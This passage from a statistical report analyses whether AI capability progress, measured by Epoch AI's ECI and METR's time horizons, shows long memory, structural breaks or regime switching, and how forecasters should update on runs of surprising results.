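| 2 | 0 | −0.105 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.060 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.040 | 0 |

The first four residuals of the invented series A were +1, 0, −1 and −1. With d = 0.3, the fractional difference at the fourth residual is −1 + 0.30 + 0 − 0.06 = −0.76. The prediction from the three earlier residuals is therefore −0.24, and the remaining −0.76 is a new shock.

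The autoregressive fractionally integrated moving average model, or ARFIMA, applies this operation and then describes the remaining short-lived dependence with a few ordinary terms. A single parameter, d, describes the long-lived dependence. The formula H = d + ½ holds only below d = 0.5, because above that the series does not have a stable spread. A random walk has d = 1. If its steps have long memory, with d = 0.3 and H = 0.8, the series has d = 1.3.

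### Effects on trends and forecasts

Suppose first that AI results scatter around a fixed trend and that their departures from it have long memory. The variance of the average of n departures is then proportional to n²ᴴ⁻². If H = 0.8, collecting ten times as many results makes the standard error of the average only 1.6 times smaller, compared with 3.2 times for independent results. For estimating the average, 13 results are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones, and 130 are equivalent to only 7. If the dependence were short-lived, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 4.8 and 44 (own calculations).

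The growth rate is less sensitive, because a departure shared by all the results moves the line up or down without tilting it. For 13 evenly spaced results with H = 0.8, ordinary regression would understate the slope's standard error by a factor of 1.6. Short-lived dependence of 0.5 gives almost the same factor, 1.7. With 130 results, the factor would rise to 2.7 under long memory and stay at 1.7 under short-lived dependence (own calculations). Compared with short-lived dependence, long memory would therefore make little difference to the precision of today's ECI trend, but later results would add less information.

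Long memory in the steps has a larger effect. The mean squared error from accumulated shocks then grows as τ²ᴴ, where τ is the forecast horizon. With H = 0.8, quadrupling the horizon multiplies this error by about 9, compared with 4 for an ordinary random walk. A typical error of two points after three months would become six points after a year, compared with four under a random walk.

### Estimating H

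Rescaled range analysis is the oldest method. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of n values, subtracts each block's average from its values, and keeps a running total of the remainders. The rescaled range is the highest point of this total minus the lowest, divided by the block's standard deviation. It grows faster with n in persistent series, because they drift further before turning back. The slope of its logarithm against log n estimates H.

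This method gives misleading results for several reasons. *How are rescaled range analyses affected by different memory and distributional properties?* notes that short-lived dependence and changes in variance both affect its results. Weron's *Estimating long range dependence* found that the uncorrected version greatly overestimates H in simulations of independent data. Weron used a corrected version, and he used only blocks of more than 50 values because shorter blocks made the estimates too variable. No AI series has enough records to fill one such block.

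Another common method uses the periodogram, which splits a series into cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variance each accounts for. Long memory adds variance to the slowest cycles. The log-periodogram method regresses the log of each cycle's variance on the log of its frequency, and the slope is about −2d. Analysts usually include only the slowest √n cycles, since faster ones also reflect short-lived dependence.

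With 13 results, that leaves three cycles. If the results were independent and evenly spaced, the estimate of d would have a standard error of 0.88 (own calculation), which is larger than the whole range of d for this kind of long memory, 0 to 0.5. The usual large-sample formula gives 0.37, which is far too small. Fitting a trend first makes the estimate worse, because the trend line absorbs much of the slowest movement, which the method needs.

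The Whittle method uses the periodogram more efficiently. It chooses the d whose predicted variances best match the observed ones. If the analyst uses every cycle and assumes no short-lived dependence, the standard error for 13 results falls to about 0.22 by the large-sample formula (own calculation). Even this optimistic standard error is too large to distinguish d = 0 from d = 0.4.

Weron's simulations give an idea of how many results would be enough. With 256 independent values, estimates of H had a standard deviation of 0.17 for the corrected rescaled range and 0.22 for the log-periodogram. The standard deviation was 0.10 for a third method, which measures scatter around lines fitted within blocks of the running total. At the recent pace, it would take 37 years to accumulate 256 ECI records (own calculation). Filling in daily values between records would not help, because the repeated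 values would show up as persistence in the estimate.

Millán, Osorio-Comparán and Lefranc (2021), in *Preliminaries on the Accurate Estimation of the Hurst Exponent Using Time Series*, set a stricter standard. Based on 11,000 simulated series, they recommend at least about 1,000 values for the Whittle method and 33,000 for the periodogram method. They could not recommend any length for the rescaled range method because its estimates were still badly biased at 65,000 values. When they applied four methods to the same day of traffic on a university's computer network, the estimates of H ranged from 0.71 to 0.95.

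The ECI records give a crude estimate of only about 0.1 for H. Squared departures from the average gain are about 1.3 times as large over four steps as over one, and the estimate assumes that they grow as τ²ᴴ over τ steps. But the same calculation would give about 0.4 even for a true random walk, whose H is 0.5, because the average gain comes from the same 12 steps, and those steps contain only three separate four-step gains (own calculations). Measurement error also lowers the estimate and could hide long memory in the underlying capability.

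### The check on 53 technologies

The closest evidence comes from the cost series that Farmer and Lafond used to test random-walk forecasts. They saw "no strong support" for long memory, because the forecast errors grew more slowly with the horizon than they would have under long memory, and they did not investigate it further. They had considered long memory highly plausible beforehand, since it arises naturally when the process behind a series changes over time.

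This result is weaker than a rejection of long memory, because the study did not fit a long-memory model. It also estimated each growth rate from only five yearly changes. In an ordinary random walk, the resulting uncertainty about the growth rate adds more to the expected squared error than the accumulated shocks do at horizons beyond five years, and it makes up 80% of that error at 20 years. This makes it hard to see how the accumulated shocks grow with the horizon.

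The check could have missed long memory as strong as H = 0.75. Farmer and Lafond accepted a model in which only neighbouring yearly changes are related, with θ = 0.63. At horizons from one to 20 years, steps with H = 0.75 would produce squared errors within 20% of that model's (own approximate calculation). Their comparison could not reliably detect a difference of this size. A value of θ = 0.25 predicts squared errors about a quarter smaller at most horizons, and they could reject it only weakly up to six years and not at all beyond that.

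Three of the series cover computing: transistors (38 data points), computer memory, or DRAM (37), and hard disk drives (20). Farmer and Lafond give no separate long-memory estimates for these series, but the θ values are low, at 0.19, 0.14 and −0.15 respectively. Steps with H = 0.75 would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.41, while θ = 0.19, the highest of the three, implies only 0.18. The standard error is at least 0.16 with so few points, so the gap is evidence against strong long memory but does not rule it out (own calculations).

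The check suggests that, for AI, a forecaster who allows for correlation between neighbouring changes may get a reasonable forecast interval without estimating H. It does not give a value of H for AI or a reason to assume that H is 0.5, because it covers yearly costs, while AI results are scores that arrive at irregular times.

### Breaks that look like long memory

A series with a few sudden changes in level can look like it has long memory. Suppose results scatter independently around a level that occasionally jumps. Two results with no jump between them share the same level, whether they are two steps apart or 200. The autocorrelation falls with distance only because more distant pairs are more likely to have a jump between them, and it falls slowly because jumps are rare.

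Granger and Hyung simulated series of 2,000 values of this kind, with independent noise of variance 1. With an expected five jumps per series, also of variance 1, the log-periodogram method gave an average d of 0.68. With 20 jumps the average was 0.88, and with five much smaller jumps, of variance 0.1, it was 0.35. In series of 200 values with five jumps of variance 1, the estimates still indicated significant long memory 82% of the time.

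Diebold and Inoue simulated series that switch between two levels. When a series had a 99% chance of staying at its current level at each step, a test at the 5% level rejected "no long memory" in 38% of series of 100 values and 91% of series of 500. With a 95% chance of staying, the rejection rate peaked at 49% for 400 values and fell to 17% for 4,000. A few switches look like slow drift, but after many switches it becomes clear that the series keeps returning to the same two levels. The version they published in 2001, *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, shows that switching can be mistaken for long memory even in very large samples.

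Short series also cause false alarms even when they contain no breaks. When Diebold and Inoue made breaks so rare that almost no series of 100 values contained one, the same test still rejected about 17% of the time, more than three times as often as it should.

These simulations concern jumps in level, but they also apply to growth rates, because a change in the growth rate is a jump in the average step size. If AI progress did speed up in 2024, an estimate of H from steps before and after that date could show long memory just because of the speedup.

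More data may not settle whether a series has long memory or occasional breaks. Granger and Hyung studied the absolute values of 17,054 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1928 to 1991. The estimated d was 0.48 overall but ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across ten subperiods. When they removed the breaks that one method found, no subperiod showed significant long memory. A second method gave negative estimates of d in several subperiods, which suggests that it removed too much. The version published in 2004, *Occasional structural breaks and long memory*, concludes that long memory and breaks are hard to tell apart, and that breaks fit the data only slightly better.

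Diebold and Inoue caution against calling the long memory in such cases spurious. A long-memory model may still be a convenient description for forecasting, and when there are only a few breaks, "long memory" and "breaks" may be two labels for the same behaviour. The two descriptions can still lead to different forecasts. If growth jumped to a new rate, a forecaster should extend that rate until there is evidence of another change. If growth has long memory around a stable average, the forecaster should expect it to drift slowly back to that average (own inference).

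Long memory can also produce false evidence of breaks. Granger and Hyung generated series of 50 values with no breaks, then tested them using a criterion similar in kind to the scores Epoch AI used to compare one trend line with two. When they allowed at most one break, they found one in 8% of series with independent values, 37% of series with d = 0.2, 69% with d = 0.4 and 99% of random walks. Slowly fading departures from a single line could therefore have made Epoch AI's two segments look better than they should.

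## Has AI progress switched from one rate to another?

AI progress probably sped up during 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons both grew faster afterwards, though the size and date of the change depend on which records and curve an analyst uses. Forecasts beyond a year or so depend heavily on how often the rate changes, and one change is far too little evidence to estimate that. Figures without a named source are this report's calculations, mostly from Epoch AI's published scores and horizons.

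### Breaks and switches

A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a series change. For a trend, the simplest version is two straight lines that meet at a date T:

y = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − T) + e

The growth rate is b₁ before T, when the third term is zero, and b₂ after T. The model has no further breaks, so a forecaster who uses it extends b₂ indefinitely.

A regime-switching model allows the rate to change again. The economist James Hamilton introduced the best-known version in 1989 to describe growth in US output. The series moves between a few states, each with its own average growth, and the analyst has to infer the current state from the data. Each state has a fixed probability p of continuing at each step, so it lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average. Hamilton estimated a quarterly p of about 0.90 for expansions and 0.76 for recessions, which gives average durations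 of about ten and four quarters.

Suppose the ECI has a slow state with an average gain of 1.5 points a quarter and a fast state with 3.5. Quarterly gains scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5, and either state has a 5% chance of ending each quarter. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the state is slow first allows for a switch. The probability of the fast state next quarter is

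0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

The next gain is 5 points. A gain that large is 9.2 times as probable in the fast state as in the slow one, so the forecaster multiplies the previous odds of the fast state, 0.14/0.86, by 9.2. The new odds are 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

Under the switching model, even a forecaster who is certain that progress is in the fast state would predict less growth than the fast rate implies, because the fast state may end. Over two years, the model predicts an average gain of 25 points, compared with 28 under a permanent break. Its range of outcomes is also wider, since progress returns to the slow rate early in some futures and not at all in others.

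### How Epoch AI dated the change

In its analysis of scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the 17 frontier records since December 2021. It tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last tenths of the period. The date with the smallest sum of squared residuals was 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them with scores that penalise extra parameters:

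AIC = n log(S/n) + 2k

BIC = n log(S/n) + k log n

Here S is the sum of squared residuals, n is the number of records, and k is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. The single line has two parameters, and the joined lines have four, including the break date.

| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converts these gaps into an evidence ratio of 13.5 on the AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 on the BIC, both favouring a break. It also resampled the records 2,000 times, and the joined lines scored better on the AIC in 90% of the samples and on the BIC in about 80%. A further bootstrap gave 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points a year for the rate before the break, 13 to 18 for the rate after it, and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

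The old rate is the weakest part of this result. Only six records precede the break, and four of them fall within 97 days at the start of the series, when the best score rose by 14.6 points. It rose by 7.2 points over the next year and by 0.8 the year after. Some of the early rise may come from where the data begin, because the first model in any data set is automatically a record. The scores are also imprecise, with a 90% interval of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023, but the old rate does depend on whether those models are included. The five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rise by 2.3 points a year in the September 2026 edition.

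One of the 17 records also seems to have the wrong date. The analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024. The later edition lists two versions of that model, with scores of 127.2 for May and 132.7 for September, so the higher score probably belongs to the September version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 with a score of 130.0, would then replace it as a record. This one substitution moves the best break date by five weeks, to the middle of May, and changes the growth rates to 8.2 and 16.2 points a year. It also slightly strengthens the case for a break.

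### Stricter tests

An analyst who searches thousands of dates for the largest change will find a fairly large one even in a series whose growth never changed. In 1993, Donald Andrews published critical values that account for this search. For a change in an average, the usual 5% threshold for the test statistic rises from 3.8 to about 8.8 in a long series when the analyst excludes the first and last 15% of the data as possible break dates. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the approach to series with several breaks.

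The same idea applies to Epoch AI's joined lines. The test statistic compares the fall in squared residuals with what remains:

F = (S₁ − S₂) / [S₂/(n − 3)]

where S₁ belongs to the single line and S₂ to the joined lines. For the 17 records, S₁ is 237 and S₂ is 138, so F is about 10. If Epoch AI had chosen the date in advance, the 5% threshold would be 4.6, and a value of 10 would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time. Allowing for the search raises the threshold to about 9.5 and the probability to about 4%, if the records were evenly spaced. The search costs less here than in Andrews' case, because moving a bend by a few weeks hardly changes the shape of the line.

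These thresholds still assume independent errors. In a long series, an autocorrelation of 0.25 between neighbouring residuals would multiply the variance of an estimated change by up to 1.7 and reduce F to about 6, well below the threshold. Epoch AI's resampling and the bootstraps of METR's trend both ignore this dependence.

A test for a break can allow for lasting shocks by using the steps between records. If shocks accumulate as in a random walk, the steps are independent, and a break is a change in the average gain per day. Among the 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the largest change comes after Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when growth rises from 0.3 points a year to 15.8. The test statistic is 8.7, almost exactly at Andrews' threshold. However, the slow period is just the 352-day step from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, so the result depends on how accurate those two models'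 scores are.

The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is therefore clear if departures from the trend are temporary and borderline if they are permanent. The 13 records since September 2024 favoured temporary departures because they were evidence against a pure random walk, but the later score of 173 weakened that evidence.

### A jump, a bend or a curve

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, on 12 September. At face value, reasoning models came too late to cause the acceleration.

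The timing may come from the method, however. A fit whose lines must meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so it has to start the steeper line early and can put the bend well before the jump that produced it. Separate lines fitted to the ECI records before o1-mini and from o1-mini onwards are about 8 points apart on o1-mini's release date. The steeper line, extended backwards, crosses the flatter one in January 2024, eight months before the jump.

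In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI allowed for a jump and compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Assumption about growth |
|---|---|
| Global linear | One constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with a possible jump between them |
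| Piecewise linear | One rate, or a single bend if the BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented linear, quadratic, power law | The rate rises gradually |
| Exponential | The rate rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Growth becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI ranked the curves by their errors in predicting results up to six months ahead. The reasoning split did best across the first three measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best.

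Epoch AI repeated the ranking with some of the data deleted and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of trials. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

By April 2026 reasoning models had already succeeded, and Epoch AI knew this when it chose the categories for the reasoning split. The ECI forecasts start from data up to June 2024, when there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The comparison therefore shows that the split describes the change well after the fact, but not that anyone could have predicted the jump.

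Non-reasoning models also sped up. Epoch AI's September 2026 data gives growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, but the 6 averages a slower period and a faster one. The best score among non-reasoning models rose about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and about 11 a year from then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Developers may have used reasoning models to help train the others, or an earlier change in training may have improved both. GPT-4 may also have been unusually far ahead of its time, which would make the growth after it look slow. The series doesn't show whether the faster pace would have continued, because Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

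Agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index mostly cover the same frontier models, so one unusually strong generation raises all three. Training aimed at programming and mathematics could also make all three accelerate without an equal change in general capability. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML V2 is consistent with this explanation, though that index also covers programming.

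The acceleration may also have been gradual. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds four trend shapes that fit METR's data about equally well. They include a quadratic and a power law, which allow growth to speed up gradually, but not a line with a break. The author considered a line that breaks at about the time of o1, but lacked the early data needed to include it in the main analysis. After adding the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the author found a visible kink.

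### The date of METR's break

Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by about 40% in October 2024, six months after the date it gives for the ECI's acceleration. The two dates may not conflict, because the METR data only loosely constrain when the change happened. The table shows joined lines fitted to the 13 records from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's older task suite, with four possible break dates.

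| Break date | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Squared residuals, relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2023 | 684 days | 150 days | 1.33 |
| 17 April 2024 | 337 days | 140 days | 1.00 |
| 5 August 2024 | 258 days | 136 days | 1.00 |
| 13 December 2024 | 218 days | 128 days | 1.35 |

April and August fit equally well. The dates in the first and last rows are roughly the limits of a 95% interval, and even that interval assumes independent errors. The estimated speed-up ranges from a factor of 1.7 to 4.6, depending on the date.

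Almost all of this uncertainty is about the past. The new doubling time stays between 128 and 150 days, so the horizon would grow by a factor of 5.4 to 7.2 in a year if the new rate continues. Forecasters therefore mostly don't need to know when the rate changed, though analysts looking for the cause of the acceleration do.

Some forecasters doubt that the faster pace will last. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the newer task suite, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The analysis forecasts a second switch, back to a slower pace, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than other uses of compute.

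### A second acceleration at Anthropic

Recent evidence suggests a further speed-up instead. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

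Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration in capability itself, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also includes models that Anthropic has not released. According to Infobae, an earlier estimate of 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, did not include the newest of these models.

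The unreleased models matter because a one-time jump and a faster rate look alike at first. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that an analyst who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to thezvi, the unreleased models' results rule this out because they continue the steeper path.

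Epoch AI's scores for public Claude models show the same ambiguity. The best Claude score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If the next period ends with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, growth is 1.3 times as fast. If it ends 12 days later with Claude Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points higher, growth is 1.7 times as fast.

The choice of baseline seems to matter less. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the past year with the 12 months before it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment. On Epoch AI's scores, Claude models improved by 13 to 14 points a year during any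 of these earlier periods.

Infobae reports that METR warns growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to a more normal pace. METR also notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement.

Evidence for a second change is weaker at the public frontier. When a line with a bend in October 2025 is fitted to the 13 ECI records since o1-mini, growth rises from 12.5 points a year before the bend to 17.0 after it, but the 95% interval for the change is −0.5 to +9.5, which includes zero. The best score in November 2026, 173, is higher than any of these lines predict, although part of that increase came from a revision of the index. A company can also speed up without the frontier speeding up as much, particularly if the company started behind.

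### One switch says little about the next

The ECI's growth rate has had one clear change in the three and a half years since GPT-4. If switches occur at random at a constant average rate, this one switch gives a 95% interval of 0.007 to 1.6 switches a year. The chance of no switch in the next two years is therefore between 4% and 99%.

Hamilton's data covered 135 quarters and included seven recessions, so the series entered and left each state several times. The ECI, by contrast, has moved from slow growth to fast growth once and has never clearly moved back. Any estimate of the probability of leaving the fast state therefore has to be based on about two years with no observed exit. Even if the fast state lasted only eight months on average, there would be a 5% chance of going that long without an exit.

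A forecaster can add a prior belief about the switching rate, but the answer then depends on the prior, even among priors that statisticians regard as assuming very little. A flat prior, which treats every switching rate as equally plausible, gives a 40% chance of no switch in two years. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on low rates, gives 51%.

Even if Anthropic's acceleration had spread to the whole frontier and counted as a second switch, the chance of no switch in two years could still be anywhere between 2% and 87%, because the estimate would rest on only two switches in three and a half years.

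A switching model also assumes that the series returns to earlier states. This suits an economy that alternates between expansion and recession. But AI progress could move to a rate that no one has observed, and past data can't provide an estimate of that rate. More data at the current rate would make the estimate of that rate more precise but wouldn't improve the estimate of the next one.

The switching probabilities may not be constant either. Cotra argues that AI's contribution to research could compound, because better models speed up the work on their successors. She also argues that the faster pace could be hard to maintain, because doubling overall progress might require speeding up researchers' work by a factor of four to nine, since experiments also need computing power, and each later improvement takes more work to find. Growth will keep accelerating instead of settling into a new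 state if the compounding is stronger than these obstacles, but if it is weaker, the fast period will end without any outside shock. A model with two fixed rates and constant probabilities represents neither case well.

### Forecasting when the rate may have changed

Forecasters have to decide how much of the past to use. Old results make the estimated rate more precise if growth was constant, and biased if it was not. The expected squared error of an estimated rate is

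bias² + variance

so including some results from before a break can reduce the error if the change was small. The usual choice of discarding everything before the estimated break ignores this, and also treats the date as known.

Averaging across windows avoids relying on a single choice. The forecaster fits the trend to several periods that all end with the latest result and takes the mean of the forecasts. For the ECI on 9 June 2027, four windows give the following:

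| Records in the fit | Growth, points a year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18, from GPT-4 | 13.6 | 174.7 |
| 17, from Claude 3 Opus | 15.8 | 178.7 |
| 13, from o1-mini | 14.2 | 176.1 |
| 8, from GPT-5 | 16.7 | 179.4 |

The average is 177.2. Leaving out only GPT-4 raises the forecast by 4 points, more than the usual standard error. The shortest window responds best to recent acceleration but doubles the standard error of the growth rate, from 0.63 points a year with 13 records to 1.3 with eight.

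The forecast interval should include the disagreement between windows. If each forecast has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as the 13-record line does, the spread between the four forecasts raises the combined standard error to about 2.5. Because the windows overlap heavily, a narrower interval would not have been justified even if their forecasts had agreed.

A forecaster can average over break dates in a similar way, giving each date a weight in proportion to

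S(T)^(−n/2)

where S(T) is the sum of squared residuals with a break at T. For METR's 13 records, a break in November 2023 gets about 15% of the weight of one in April 2024, while August 2024 gets almost the same weight as April. The resulting forecast uses a doubling time of roughly 140 days. These weights again assume independent errors, and dependence would spread them more evenly across the dates.

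Neither kind of averaging accounts for future breaks. To include them, a forecaster has to choose a switching rate and a range of possible new growth rates, largely by judgement. Suppose the forecaster estimates the switching rate from the Jeffreys prior and the single observed switch, and assumes that a switch is equally likely to double or halve growth. The chance of a switch within a year is then 31%, and the standard error of a one-year forecast from the 13-record line rises from 1.6 points to about 4.

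## How much should a run of surprising results change a forecast?

A run of results above the trend should change a forecast by less than the same number of independent results would, because one cause can produce the whole run. It should usually still change the forecast, since one possible cause is a lasting rise in the growth rate. A lasting rise moves results further and further above the old trend, while a temporary shock does not, so how long a run lasts is more informative than how many results it contains.

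### The probability of a run

If the trend is correct and departures from it are independent, each result has a one in two chance of landing above the line. The probability that five in a row land above it is then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

Suppose instead that neighbouring departures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6. If they are normally distributed, the probability that two neighbours fall on the same side of the line is

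q = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 0.70. The first result still has a one in two chance of being above the line, but each of the next four has a 0.70 chance of staying there. The probability of the run is ½ × q⁴ = 0.12, or about 1 in 8. This treats the signs as a Markov chain, in which only the latest result's side affects the next one's. The approximation is slightly low. For three results it gives 0.248, and the exact value is 0.257.

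Forecasters also rarely choose the five results in advance. They look through a whole series and notice a run somewhere in it. The chance that thirteen results include a run of at least five above the line is 15% if the results are independent and 40% if q = 0.70.

To interpret a run of high results, a forecaster has to compare how probable it is under a faster growth rate and under an unchanged trend. Suppose a faster rate would put each new result above the old trend line with probability 0.9. If departures from an unchanged trend are independent, each result has a 0.5 probability of being above the line. Each high result is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under the faster rate, and five of them multiply the odds of a faster rate by 19. If departures persist, a shock that lifted the first result would probably lift the next one too. The first high result still has a factor of 1.8,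 but each later one has a probability of 0.70 under the unchanged trend, so its factor is 0.9/0.70, or about 1.3. The five together multiply the odds by 4.8. A forecaster who began with a 10% belief in a faster rate should then end at 35%, whereas treating the results as independent would give 68%.

### METR's results in 2025

METR's measurements in 2025 were such a run. In February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The table extends that value at the long-run doubling time of 207 days and at a faster one of 137 days (4.5 months). Lifland and Jurkovic chose the faster figure in *Timelines Forecast* (2025) as of March 2025, before any of the four later models came out, so it wasn't fitted to this run.

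| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 207-day doubling | Forecast, 137-day doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Miss from 207-day forecast, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 min | 78 min | 121 min (74–201) | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 80 min | 93 min | 101 min (58–170) | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 min | 138 min | 214 min (117–480) | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 239 min | 320 min (170–729) | 1.10 |

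All four models beat the 207-day forecast, and for three of them the forecast is below METR's whole interval. One faster rate can explain all of these results, so they need not be separate refutations of the old trend. If the horizon had doubled every 104 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the forecasts would be 84, 107, 180 and 373 minutes, with two results above and two below.

All four forecasts also start from METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if that estimate is too low, they are all too low. Suppose the old trend is right and the five models' departures from it are independent and equally variable. The four later models will then all beat their forecasts whenever Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls lowest relative to the trend, which has a probability of 1 in 5, compared with 1 in 16 for getting four heads in four coin tosses.

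The difference is clearer on METR's older task suite. All nine later models from 2025 listed there reached or exceeded the 207-day forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, though Claude Sonnet 4 did so by less than a minute. If the results were independent and each had an even chance of meeting the forecast, the probability of this would be 1 in 512. Accounting for the shared starting point raises it to 1 in 10.

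The sizes of the misses contain more information than their signs. Let m be a model's miss from the 207-day forecast and d the miss that the 137-day rate predicts, both in doublings. The four values of d are 0.13, 0.21, 0.40 and 0.67. If each miss were a separate test with a normal error of standard deviation s, the logarithm of the ratio between the two explanations would be

Σ(md − d²/2)/s²

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, says the usual error bars are a factor of about two in each direction, so s is roughly half a doubling. The formula then gives 3.95, so the four misses are 52 times as probable under the faster rate.

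The results share a starting point, so the forecaster adds Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a fifth result, with m and d both zero, then subtracts the average m from each m and the average d from each d. This lowers the ratio from 52 to 3. A forecaster who gave the faster rate a 25% chance at the start of the run should now give it 50%, rather than the 95% that would come from counting the misses separately.

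The exact ratio depends on the measurement error, but the part that the models share cancels when they are compared. If the remaining error for each model is only 0.35 doublings, the ratio rises to 9. Counting the results separately would then give more than 3,000, which still greatly exaggerates the evidence.

These probabilities lead to different forecasts. The horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year at the old rate and 6.3-fold at the faster rate. Averaging the number of doublings, weighted by the probability of each rate, gives a forecast of 4.0-fold growth before the run, 4.6-fold after a correct update, and 6.1-fold after an update that counts each miss separately.

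### A faster rate or a shared lift

The old rate could also have continued while something such as a possible one-time gain from reinforcement learning lifted all the models after Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a similar amount.

If the rate is faster, the misses should grow in proportion to time, so Claude Opus 4.5's should be about five times o3's, whereas a shared lift should make all the misses about equal. Opus 4.5's miss is 1.4 times o3's, which is closer to what a lift predicts, but Claude Opus 4's miss is much smaller than both of theirs. If we assume a lift is typically half a doubling in either direction, the four results together are about 2.5 times as probable under a faster rate as under a shared lift, which is weak evidence for the faster rate. On the older task suite, the misses were 0.50, 0.20, 0.51 and 1.05 doublings, which looks more like acceleration.

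The next large result doesn't settle the question either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the forecast with a 207-day doubling time had reached 3.2 hours. METR's estimate of about 12 hours is 1.9 doublings above that, so the gap seems to have kept growing. But without METR's public tasks, the estimate drops to about seven hours and the miss to 1.1 doublings, the same as for Opus 4.5. A shared lift would explain that well.

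METR described the growth it measured over 2025 as consistent with historical trends. Four results have little effect on a trend that covers almost seven years, so they can look ordinary against that trend even if they were surprising compared with a forecast made just before them.

### Dismissing a lasting change

Even if a run of surprising results has a single cause, that cause can be permanent, so a forecaster can also err by treating the run as one lucky streak and leaving the forecast unchanged. If the horizon doubles every 137 days, a forecaster who keeps using 207 days will make forecasts that are too low by a factor of 1.9 after a year and 3.5 after two, even if they start from the correct current value.

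Kwa and colleagues had already noted in March 2025 that the trend may have accelerated in 2024, though *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. That is thin evidence, but it makes a permanent change more believable than if someone had proposed it only after the run to explain the misses.

Evidence about a growth rate also builds up quickly. The table covers a case in which the doubling time has fallen from 207 to 137 days, a new result arrives every 60 days, and each result has an error of half a doubling. It shows how many times more probable the results would typically be under the new rate than under the old one.

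| Time since the change | Independent errors | Neighbouring errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 18 months | 37 | 8 |
| 24 months | 2,900 | 58 |

When results are serially dependent, a forecaster needs several more months of them to conclude that the rate of progress is faster than forecast. A forecaster who suspects a temporary shock has good reason to wait after one year of misses. But if the misses keep growing for two years, the shock would have to be growing too, which for forecasting purposes is hardly different from a faster rate.

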